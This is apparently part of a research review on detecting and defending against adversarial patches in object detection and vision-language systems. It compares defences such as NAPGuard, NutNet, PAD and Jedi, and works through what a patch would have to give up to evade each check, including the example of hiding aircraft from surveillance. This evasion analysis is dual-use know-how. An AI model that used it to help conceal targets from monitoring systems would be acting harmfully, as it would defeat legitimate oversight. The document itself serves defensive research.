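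A patch can also make a detector report a person who isn't there. When Zheng and colleagues tested this attack on YOLOv2, the AP for these false people was 35.43 without a defence, and lower is better here. PAD and NutNet reduced it to zero, LGS to 3.13, and Jedi only to 19.26. Ad-YOLO barely changed it, because its own detector classified the patch as a person.

### Finding the patch and recovering the person

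NAPGuard's masks fit the patches much more closely than any other defense's, but the attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average in accuracy. On AdvPatch, for instance, NAPGuard's masks overlapped the patches by 65% and NutNet's by 21%, yet the detector's average precision (AP) was nearly the same with NAPGuard (74.4) as with NutNet (72.3).

A simple example shows how the two measures come apart. With overlap calculated as in AP@0.5, take a patch of 100 pixels and three possible masks:

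- One covers 40 pixels in the middle of the patch. The overlap is 40%, and the hole may be enough to break the attack.
- Another covers the whole patch and 150 pixels of the wall behind the person. The overlap is again 40%, and the extra masking does no harm.
- The last covers the whole patch and 150 pixels of the person's head and shoulders. The overlap is still 40%, but the mask may now hide the person as well as the patch did.

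Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should rank defences by the AP of the attacked object. That is sensible for a defence that repairs images automatically. But an operator who receives an alert can use a mask on the right spot even if it does little to restore the detector's performance, so NAPGuard's accurate outlines may be more useful for raising alerts than NutNet's slightly higher AP.

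Neither measure counts false alarms. Zheng and colleagues suggest an indirect test for defences that mask too much background. They calculate overlap both by pooling the pixels of all images and by averaging image by image, and treat a pooled figure lower than the average as a warning sign. PAD shows this sign. NutNet does not, although they list it in their supplement, along with LGS, as tending to mistake background for patches, so the test seems to miss some of the problem.

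The AP on clean images is the nearest substitute for a count of false alarms. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, which had all learned from example patches, left it almost unchanged, while LGS lowered it by six points and Jedi by nearly five. Fixed rules about pixels evidently masked people's clothing and outlines more often. However, masking something other than a person, such as a hedge, doesn't lower the AP for people, so NAPGuard would have scored the same 92.68 whether it had marked nothing in those 1,000 images or a hedge in every one.

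### How naturalistic patches get through

Most defences gained little on the two naturalistic patches from the earlier frequency comparison, the dog (GNAP) and the Pomeranian (DM-NAP). The table shows how many points of AP each defence added:

| Defence | AdvPatch (AP 33.89 undefended) | GNAP (73.48) | DM-NAP (71.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 40.47 | 7.78 | 2.78 |
| NutNet | 38.43 | 7.02 | 10.09 |
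| PAD | 34.47 | 9.67 | 13.36 |
| Ad-YOLO | 23.45 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| SAC | 18.48 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| DIFFender | 17.70 | −5.97 | 0.85 |

Part of the contrast arises because the naturalistic patches are weaker attacks. AP was 92.70 on clean images and 73.48 under GNAP, so even a perfect defence could add only about 19 points against GNAP, compared with 59 against AdvPatch. NAPGuard recovered 69% of the AP lost to AdvPatch, 40% of that lost to GNAP and 13% of that lost to DM-NAP. PAD recovered 59%, 50% and 62%, so by this measure it did about as well on naturalistic patches as on AdvPatch. These shares are approximate because a patch also covers part of the person, which no defence can restore.

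The trained networks do perform worse on naturalistic patches. The overlap between NAPGuard's masks and the patches fell from 65% on AdvPatch to 11% on GNAP and 35% on DM-NAP, and SAC hardly marked the naturalistic patches.

Zheng and colleagues argue that naturalistic patches are harder to detect because they are unfamiliar, not because their high frequencies are less conspicuous. PAD's steady results support this explanation better than their frequency histograms do, since PAD isn't trained on example patches and so can't favour the kinds it was trained on.

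An exception in the supplement shows that an unfamiliar patch can evade a trained defence without looking natural. TC-EGA, a version of the garment attack AdvTexture, does not imitate any ordinary picture. But the TC-EGA patch made for YOLOv2 was far from all the other patches in Fréchet Inception Distance, and it got past both NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. With NAPGuard in place, AP was 47 under this patch, 56 under DM-NAP and 68 under AdvPatch. On the same detector, the GNAP dog was fairly close to the ordinary patches, so if the explanation is right, trained defences should handle it well. Zheng and colleagues do not discuss this case, though it would be a useful check.

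Their main support comes from retraining. They trained three defences again on their own collection, leaving out some attacks, including two patterns for clothing called AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. The table gives AP before and after:

| Attack | In the new training set? | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | Yes | 56.5 → 73.3 | 65.5 → 72.1 | 78.5 → 85.1 |
| GNAP | Yes | 70.0 → 76.9 | 72.9 → 78.5 | 79.0 → 85.4 |
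| DM-NAP | Yes | 68.5 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 85.7 |
| AdvCloak | No | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| AdvTshirt | No | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Retrained NAPGuard reached roughly the same AP on AdvPatch as on the two dogs, as one would expect if unfamiliarity had been the problem. Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.09 points across seven attacks and three defences. Without SAC's large gain on AdvCloak, the average is about 12.5.

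I don't think this excludes the other explanation, though.

The new training set contained GNAP and DM-NAP patches, so the retrained networks may have learned the fine detail of those dog images as easily as any other feature. The set was also roughly six times the size of the one NAPGuard was trained on, which could have helped even if the patches were no more varied. The comparison on naturalistic patches leaves out LGS and Jedi, the two checks that depend most directly on pixel detail. A stricter test would train a defence on patches that look like dogs and test it on patches that look like flowers.

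More training examples do not always help. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on APRICOT, the collection of photographed patches, its AP fell from 52 to 44 on AdvCloak and from 50 to 41 on AdvTshirt. An airfield operator who retrains a check on the wrong kind of patch could also make it worse.

### Printed patches and a phone camera

For the physical tests, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro, varying the distance, light and viewing angle. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. In brighter light, the defences did better and the attacks were weaker.

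Except for PAD, methods that had done well on pasted patches generally did well here too. PAD found and removed the patches, but it also tended to mark people as patches, so the detector still missed the people. A plausible reason is that, without a difference in compression history, PAD relies mainly on finding regions that differ from their surroundings. A person standing in front of a wall is such a region, so PAD may black out the entire person. On an airfield, the equivalent error would be blacking out the aircraft.

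### Detectors that already know the patch

Training a detector on known patches gives the best figures. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) pasted ten patches published by Thys and colleagues and by Adhikari and colleagues into 1,667 satellite image tiles from RarePlanes, a collection of aircraft images. Van Etten explains in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that the size and position of each patch were random. A detector trained on these tiles reached an F1 score of 0.999 on 1,029 test images, or about two errors for every 1,000 patches found.

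The test images carried the same ten patches as the training images, so the detector only had to recognise patterns it had already seen. The patches were also pasted in digitally, so they were not softened by printing and photographing. The result shows that a defender who has a copy of the attacker's patch can detect it in an image file.

In a second study, Van Etten optimised 24 new patches to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans in VisDrone, a varied collection of drone photographs. He made many of them semi-transparent, hoping they would be harder to spot. The larger and more opaque patches fooled the vehicle detector best but were also easier to find. He trained a patch detector on ten of the patches and tested it on all 24. Its average F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the vehicle detector on vehicles without patches. He based his claim that the patches were "24% more detectable"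 than the vehicles on the ratio of these two scores.

The comparison somewhat favors the patch detector. The vehicle detector also had to classify the type of vehicle correctly, so labeling a van as a car counted as an error. And 0.55 is a low score to beat, since many VisDrone vehicles are only a few dozen pixels long.

The patch detector averaged an F1 of 0.64 on the 14 patches outside its training set, not far below its 0.75 on the ten inside it. But many of the 14 seem closely related to the training patches, judging by their names and settings. The detector did far worse on two greyscale patches, with F1 scores of only 0.13 and 0.12. One of them was the most effective of all 24 at hiding vehicles, cutting the vehicle detector's F1 to 0.25. Van Etten suspects that the patch detector missed the greyscale patches because its training patches were colourful.

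In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) measured the effect of unfamiliar patches more systematically. They applied ten patches to photographs from ImageNet and MS COCO, then trained simple classifiers to tell patched images from clean ones using features from existing neural networks. When the test images carried the same patch as the training images, the best combination of classifier and features was right about 99% of the time. When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on MS COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet.

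The method that did best on familiar patches was among those that lost the most on unfamiliar ones, so someone who tests only on known patches can choose the wrong check. Results also depended on the training patch. On MS COCO, the best combination averaged 86% after training on one patch and 73% after training on another. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect results on familiar patches can give "a false sense of security". A real defender would train on more than one patch, and the retraining by Zheng and colleagues suggests that a varied collection would narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar patches.

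### Checks that protect or use vision-language models

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested PAD on OpenVLA, a model that moves a robot arm based on a camera image and a written instruction. In simulated tasks, the arm succeeded 68.75% of the time without a patch and never with one. It succeeded 67.92% of the time with a plain grey square of the same size, so the patch's pattern caused the failures, not the fact that it covered part of the image. With the adversarial patch present, PAD raised the success rate to 40.83%. The paper's own defence, which tracks how the model's attention shifts when part of the image changes, raised it to 52.92%.

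PAD also beat APEX, the method that searches near faint detections. On the two groups of tasks where Zhu and colleagues tested both, PAD had a success rate of 59% and APEX had 47.5%. But even a faster version of PAD raised the time for each decision from 0.27 to 2.42 seconds.

Unnecessary interventions by their own defence reduced the success rate from 67.92% to 59.17% when the "patch" was the harmless grey square, mostly by disrupting the longest tasks. They did not run PAD on the grey squares or on clean scenes, so how much it would lower the success rate there is unknown.

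NutNet did much worse on photographed patches than its place in the benchmark would suggest. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, built a defence for models that describe driving scenes, and tested the original NutNet on APRICOT for comparison. It had an accuracy of 41.12% and an F1 score of 58.28%. Every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, and the two figures fit a test with no clean images, in which accuracy is simply the share of patches found:

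$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.4112}{1 + 0.4112} \approx 0.583$$

NutNet therefore missed well over half of the photographed patches, at least with the threshold used here. A modified version by Peng and colleagues flagged 85.6% of the photographs as attacked, but that test cannot show whether it also flags more images without patches.

A vision-language model can also check images for adversarial patches. In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) give such a model similar-looking examples from a growing database of known attacks and ask it to judge whether a new image contains a patch. They report accuracies of up to 95% with the open model UI-TARS-72B-DPO and 98% with Gemini 2.0. The method needs no training, but it still compares new images with previously collected attacks.

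### One million images, one hundred patches

Suppose a surveillance system collects one million images, of which 100 contain a patch. A check finds 95% of the patched images and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It raises

$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \quad \text{true alerts and} \quad 999{,}900 \times 0.01 = 9{,}999 \quad \text{false ones.}$$

Only about one alert in 106 is real. At ten seconds per alert, an operator would need 28 hours to check them all, still far less than the 2,800 hours needed to check every image. But after a hundred false alerts in a row, the operator may dismiss the real one too.

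Some of the error rates from earlier tests give a sense of the range. The table applies them to the same million images:

| Check and test | Patched images found | Clean images flagged | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvinte and colleagues' residual check, strong patches | 95% | 0.03% | 95 | 300 |
| Arvinte and colleagues' residual check, weak patches | 95% | 6.67% | 95 | 66,700 |
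| Zeng and colleagues' spectral check, white squares | 90.5% | 2% | 91 | 20,000 |
| Gemini 2.0 with a database of attacks | 98% (assumed) | 2% (assumed) | 98 | 20,000 |
| Bunzel and colleagues' error level analysis, real-world photographs | 80% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 80 | 200,000 |

The assumed rates are based on an even split of errors between patched and clean images. The first three rows come from photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, so checking large aerial tiles window by window would probably raise more false alarms per image.

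If two checks made independent errors, requiring them to agree would greatly reduce false alarms. With the rates in the first example, they would raise 90 true alerts and 100 false ones. But entropy, wavelet and gradient checks all respond to busy texture, so gravel or a fence would often set off two at once. Pairing one of them with a check on the model's output, as Jedi-detect does, should work better.

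False alerts from a fixed camera may also be less of a burden than you would expect from their number. If the same fence causes 3,000 of them, an operator can dismiss the whole group after looking at one, or tell the system to ignore that part of the picture. But an attacker who noticed this could put a patch there, where it would be more likely to be missed.

Automatic repair avoids the large number of alerts but makes small errors on the 999,900 clean images. In the benchmark, Jedi gained 28 points of AP on patched images and lost nearly five on clean ones. If AP could be added up image by image, which is only roughly right, an attacked image would have to matter about 1,700 times as much as a clean one for Jedi to be worthwhile here, and about four times as much for NAPGuard.

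For half of all alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.0095%, or about one clean image in 10,500. None of these tests was large enough to show a rate that low. If a check raises no false alarms in $n$ clean images, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so a tester would need more than 31,000 clean images with no false alarms. Even if all 1,029 images in Van Etten's first test had been clean and none had raised a false alarm, the true rate could still have been 0.3%, which means about 2,900 false alarms in a million images.

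## What would a patch have to give up to pass these checks?

To pass these checks, a patch has to be smoother, fainter or more ordinary-looking than one designed without these limits. In most of the defenders' own tests, such a limit weakened the attack but did not make it useless. Requiring smoothness seems to weaken an attack only slightly, and requiring low entropy somewhat more. The attack weakens most when evading one defence requires the opposite of what evading another requires.

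| Check | What the patch needs | A simple pattern that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between neighbouring pixels (LGS) | Smoothness | A slow fade from black to white |
| Local entropy (Jedi) | Few shades in any window | A black-and-white checkerboard |
| Wavelet amplitude (ASD) | Low contrast at every scale examined | A faint pattern on grey |
| File size | About the same compressibility as the surface it covers | A picture of similar concrete |
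| Recompression error | The same compression history as the background | Anything photographed in the scene |
| Human viewer | A plausible appearance | A stain or a unit's marking |

None of these patterns would hide an aircraft. The attacker has to find one that does within the same limits, and those limits can conflict. The slow fade fails the entropy check because it uses so many shades, while the checkerboard fails the gradient check because its steps are so abrupt. A patch that passes both needs large areas of nearly uniform colour.

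### An attacker who knows the whole check

Arvinte and colleagues tested their residual check against an attacker who knew the classifier, the denoiser, the weights of the network that scores the residual, and the confidence margin of 3. The attacker used the Carlini–Wagner method to alter small photographs so that the classifier would give each a randomly chosen wrong label. An attempt succeeded only if the classifier gave that label and the check did not flag the image.

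| | Attack that keeps the change small | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fooled the classifier, attacker unaware of the check | 50.1% | 46.3% |
| Attempts that fooled the classifier and passed the check, attacker fully informed | 22.82% | 32.05% |
| Images for which at least one of 40 positions worked, attacker fully informed | 72.65% | 87.8% |

The constrained attack lost more than half of its successes when its patches also had to pass the check, and the unrestricted attack lost about a third. But the check would have caught most patches from an attacker who didn't know about it. If the published detection accuracies (85.62% and 98.55%) are the shares of these attacks that the check caught, only about 7% and 0.7% of attempts both fooled the classifier and passed the check. Knowing about the check therefore helped the attacker a lot, especially in the unrestricted case.

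The informed attacker also had to change the pictures more. Among successful attacks, the average distortion, measured as the overall distance between the original and altered images, rose from 0.247 to 0.3 for the constrained attack and from 0.3 to 0.375 for the unrestricted one. The patches had smoother textures and gentler colour changes, and Arvinte and colleagues describe them as almost natural.

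They had predicted that smoothness would weaken an attack because it leaves the attacker fewer values to choose freely. A colour patch of 6 × 6 pixels has 108 values, three per pixel. If each block of 2 × 2 pixels must be one colour, only 27 values can be chosen freely, so the attacker has far fewer patterns to choose from.

About 27% of images resisted the constrained attack at all 40 positions tested. If the positions were independent, a 22.82% chance of success at each would let an attacker succeed somewhere in almost every image, so some pictures must be much harder to attack than others. The 40 positions were sampled from 676 possible ones, and Arvinte and colleagues think a full search could raise the success rate to 100%.

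Partial knowledge of the check helped the attacker much less. In another test, the attacker had the training data and the check's results on it, but not the check itself. The attacker trained a substitute that agreed with the real check 98% of the time, then designed patches to pass the substitute. All of these patches fooled the classifier, but only 15.22% also got past the real check. A surveillance team therefore has good reason to keep its check secret, though relying on secrecy alone would be unwise.

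A determined attacker could probably achieve higher success rates than these. The denoiser has no usable gradient, so Arvinte and colleagues had to approximate one, and a better approximation might find more patches that pass. On the other hand, the photographs were only 32 × 32 pixels and nobody printed the patches.

### Limited contrast and the wavelet check

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of adapting AdvPatch to ASD, their wavelet defence. One optimised the patch with the whole defence in place. Another added a penalty for wavelet detail. The last confined the patch to a range of brightness too narrow for its pattern to reach ASD's thresholds. The table gives the AP@0.5 of Faster R-CNN for people, so a lower figure means a more successful attack:

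| Version of AdvPatch | Wavelet mask alone | Wavelet mask and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Not adapted to the defence | 83.75 | 93.21 |
| Optimised through the whole defence | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Penalty for wavelet detail | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Limited brightness range | 58.78 | 92.71 |

An ordinary AdvPatch lowered the undefended detector's AP from about 96 to 37. Against the mask alone, the low-contrast patch still lowered AP by about 38 points, nearly two-thirds as much, even though its wavelet amplitudes were lower than those of the ordinary photographs. Strong amplitudes are therefore typical of unconstrained patches, but an attack on a normally trained detector can work without them.

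The combination works better because adversarial training makes the detector resistant to faint patterns. Zhang and colleagues use a bound on the wavelet coefficients to explain what each method contributes. The wavelet strength of a block of 2 × 2 pixels is twice the standard deviation of its four values. If no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the four changes have a standard deviation of at most $\varepsilon$, reached when two are $\varepsilon$ and two are $-\varepsilon$. The block's strength therefore changes by at most $2\varepsilon$.

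The block's average-like value, half the sum of the four, can also change by at most $2\varepsilon$. These values form the image for the next level, so the same argument applies again with a limit twice as large. At level $i$, the detail coefficients of the change therefore satisfy

$$|D_i| \le 2^i\varepsilon$$

ASD's threshold at level $i$ is $2^{i-1} \times 0.17$, which doubles from one level to the next as well. On a plain background, a change therefore cannot reach the threshold at any level if

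$$2^i\varepsilon < 2^{i-1} \times 0.17, \quad \text{or} \quad \varepsilon < 0.085$$

That is just under 22 of 255 brightness levels. The mask misses such faint changes, but the detector had been trained to withstand adversarial changes of up to 8 levels. If an attacker strengthens the pattern to overcome this training, the mask can find it more easily.

The bound leaves a gap, because changes of between 8 and 22 levels are stronger than the training covered but too weak for the mask. It also holds in only one direction, since a plain square can change every pixel by a lot and still have no wavelet detail in its interior.

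The tests support combining the two defences more strongly than the proof does. Against AdvPatch, AP was 55.46 with adversarial training alone and 58.78 with the mask alone, but 88.00 or higher with both. The low-contrast patch did the most damage of the three against the mask alone, but the least against the combination.

Lowering the threshold to catch low-contrast patches can make detection worse. When Zhang and colleagues reduced it from 0.17 to 0.05, AP against AdvPatch fell from 88.00 to 71.21, presumably because the mask began to blur the people as well. The results also depend on the detector. With both defences, AP under AdvPatch was 77.52 for FCOS, another common detector, and 60.49 for a version of YOLOv8, close to the 64.70 that the same system scored on clean images.

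### Covering more of the object

An attacker who gives up contrast can make up for it with area. AdvTexture and AdvCaT both cover a person's clothing, but AdvCaT has to use four camouflage colours. Zhang and colleagues tested the two on computer-rendered people, adapting the patterns to each defence:

| Defence | AP under AdvTexture | AP under AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Wavelet mask | 15.86 | 4.71 |
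| Adversarial training | 29.08 | 39.59 |
| Both | 70.08 | 54.64 |

Restricting the pattern to four colours barely weakened the attack on the undefended detector, since both AdvCaT and AdvTexture hid almost everybody. Against the adversarially trained detector, AP was about ten points higher under AdvCaT than under AdvTexture, but AdvCaT became the stronger attack when the mask was added. The mask raised AP by 41 points under AdvTexture and by only 15 under AdvCaT, whose muted colours keep its wavelet amplitudes low. The resulting AP of 54.64 under AdvCaT was the combined defence's worst in this series of tests. With FCOS, AP under AdvCaT was only 31.77.

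This is not possible for a small patch on a wing, but it might be for a net or tarpaulin over the whole aircraft. Camouflage colours would also look less out of place on an airfield.

A pattern that gets past one check may still be caught by another if its maker planned for only one. In videos of people wearing real AdvCaT clothes, which were designed without any defence in mind, the wavelet mask alone restored AP to only 19%, but LGS restored it to 98.8% and Jedi to 92.9%. When the attacker adapted a rendered pattern to each of these last two defences, AP was 4.25% with LGS and 0.70% with Jedi. The change from videos to rendered images may explain part of the difference, but a gap of more than 90 points is hard to attribute to that change alone.

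Adversarial training designed for visible patterns could help against camouflage. The detector in these tests was trained only against faint changes to the whole image. *PBCAT* (2025) describes such training for patches and clothing textures, and reports a 29.7% improvement in detection accuracy over earlier defences against one texture attack.

### Smoothness is cheaper than low entropy

Zheng and colleagues found LGS easier to bypass than Jedi. LGS targets steep changes between pixels, but only some patches have these, so an attack can work without them. An attacker can avoid them by giving more weight to smoothness, as many already do. Jedi targets high entropy, which they consider common to patches in general, and they argue that suppressing it also suppresses the attack.

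Tarchoun and colleagues, who developed Jedi, reached a similar conclusion. When they limited a patch's entropy during optimisation, the patch escaped detection but lost much of its effect on the model. This fits their earlier observation that entropy rises as a patch becomes more effective. An entropy limit still leaves the attacker some freedom, since even two shades can form a great many patterns.

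Scores from Zhang and colleagues partly support this ranking. Here is AP under AdvPatch when the attacker adapted to each check:

| Detector | No pixel check | LGS | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary training | 36.99 | 24.76 | 64.40 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial training | 55.46 | 63.27 | 72.04 |
| FCOS, adversarial training | 30.54 | 41.89 | 37.20 |
| YOLOv8, adversarial training | 38.32 | 47.93 | 43.67 |

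On Faster R-CNN with ordinary training, Jedi did far better than LGS and also beat the wavelet mask's 58.78. The informed attacker did more damage to that detector with LGS in place than without it. But LGS was slightly ahead of Jedi on FCOS and YOLOv8. Jedi's advantage also depended on the attack. Under AdvTshirt, which places a larger patch on a shirt, AP on the same Faster R-CNN was only 27.36 with Jedi, compared with 60.16 with the wavelet mask.

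Jedi's 64.40 should also be read with caution, because Zhang and colleagues attacked it using gradients calculated as if Jedi left the image unchanged. The optimiser got feedback on whether a patch survived, but the gradients didn't directly indicate how to lower its entropy. The score is therefore evidence that Jedi withstood this particular attack, and a patch designed for low entropy might do better.

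Results for SAC, the segmentation network trained on example patches, depend heavily on how the adaptive attack is designed. Zheng and colleagues single it out as easy to bypass. But Zhang and colleagues measured an AP of 57.72 with SAC using the same approximation as for Jedi, almost as high as with their own mask.

Trained checks may be easy to evade, because the patch only has to differ from the training examples. In Van Etten's drone study, the patch detector mostly missed a greyscale patch. That patch was also the most effective in the study, so giving up colour apparently did not weaken it.

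### Checks on the network's response

To pass a check that looks for a region's influence on the network, a patch would have to give up the influence that makes it work. *Jujutsu* (2021) describes one such check, which looks for areas that have an unusual effect on a classifier. In its developers' tests, an attacker could not avoid detection without significantly weakening the attack. A patch designed to keep working with only 50% or 75% of the suspicious features masked also had a lower success rate.

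The conflict is not always so strict. *We Can Always Catch You* also uses a heat map of influence to recognise patches, but it introduces new patches that evade this check, so it adds another check that does not depend on the signature. A patch must have some influence on the output, but that influence need not have the shape that a given check detects.

PAD and DIFFender held up fairly well in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, for a different reason. PAD depends on a large segmentation model and DIFFender on an image generator with random steps, and both make it hard for the attacker to calculate useful gradients. The attacker therefore needs more computation, but the patch does not have to be weaker. A better optimisation method could remove this protection, but it would not remove the conflict between low entropy and attack strength, if that conflict is real.

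### An ordinary file size and a plausible look

A patch would have to give up very little to pass a file-size check, since even a large patch only has to compress about as well as the surface it covers. AdvDrop shows that an attack on a whole image can succeed while making the file smaller, but nobody appears to have measured how much a limit on compressed size would weaken a patch.

An attacker who prints the patch gives up nothing to pass the recompression error check. PAD, by Jing and colleagues, uses this check but also measures how much a region has in common with its surroundings. To weaken that second clue, an attacker would have to make the patch resemble its surroundings, which would require a new design for each background.

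A plausible appearance makes a patch less effective, at least for the two dog patches in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Without a defence, each lowered the detectors' average AP by only about a third as much as AdvPatch did.

The dog patches seem to give up too much attack strength if the attacker's aim is to defeat an automatic repair. Most defences removed AdvPatch, the ordinary patch, much more successfully than the dogs, but AdvPatch had so much more effect to begin with that it usually remained the stronger attack. With SAC in place, for example, AP was 52 under AdvPatch and over 70 under either dog. Across the six defences in that comparison, a dog did more damage than AdvPatch only once, when AP with NAPGuard in place was 74.0 under DM-NAP and 74.4 under AdvPatch.

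An attacker may do better with a weaker patch if the check alerts an operator instead of repairing the image. AdvPatch would still hide more people, but an alert would expose it, while a weaker patch that raised no alarm could keep working. An attacker who needs to hide one aircraft for several weeks might accept a patch that fails in many frames, as long as nobody investigates the failures.

Zhang and colleagues report an AP of at least 89.62 against naturalistic patches with the wavelet mask and adversarial training. They used five ready-made patches from earlier research, so nobody had adapted them to the defence. They also give no undefended scores for these patches, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to the defence rather than to weak patches.

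### Would a viewer and a machine together catch more?

Suppose that a viewer catches 37% of patches, the rate for the blended patches of Bai and colleagues, and that a machine check catches 60%. If their misses are independent, together they catch

$$1 - (1-0.37)(1-0.60) = 0.748$$

or about 75%. But the two rates alone don't settle the matter. If the viewer notices only patches that the machine has already found, the combination catches 60%. If the viewer notices mostly those that the machine misses, it can catch as many as 97%.

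Some patches are probably harder for both. Imagine that half the patches are garish and half are smooth and natural-looking:

| Patches | Viewer catches | Machine catches | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garish | 60% | 90% | 96% |
| Smooth and natural-looking | 14% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 37% | 60% | 68% |

The average rates are unchanged, and the misses are independent within each group, but the combined rate has fallen from 75% to 68%. An attacker who knows about both checks would use only smooth, natural-looking patches, so the relevant rate is 40%.

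These rates are invented, and no one has measured how often viewers and machine checks miss the same patches. There is some evidence that one design can weaken both kinds of check. The patches that Arvinte and colleagues described as almost natural came from an attacker trying only to pass the machine check, but the description was the researchers' own impression of tiny images, which they did not test with viewers. AdvCaT's camouflage colours make the clothing less noticeable and keep its wavelet amplitudes low. *NAPGuard* (2024) reports that earlier patch detectors have low precision on naturalistic patches and generalise poorly to them.

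But looking natural does not always help a patch pass an automated check. The benchmark's dog patches contained about as much fine detail as ordinary patches, so a check that measures detail might still find them. Smoothing away the fur could help a patch pass that check, but it might also make the dog less convincing to a person or the patch less effective against the detector.

Adding a viewer also adds false alarms. Viewers in the study by Bai and colleagues marked about 12% of untouched images. If a machine check independently flags 5% of such images and either alarm counts, the combined false-positive rate is about 16%. Requiring both to agree would reduce the rate to 0.6% but catch only 22% of the patches in the independent example.

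The wavelet mask and adversarial training avoid much of this difficulty because they require nearly opposite things of a patch. An inspector choosing two pixel checks could similarly pair entropy with gradients, since the entropy check would flag a slow fade and the gradient check would flag a two-colour pattern. A patch made of large areas of nearly uniform colour would still pass both, and the defenders' tests have not established whether such a patch could hide an aircraft.
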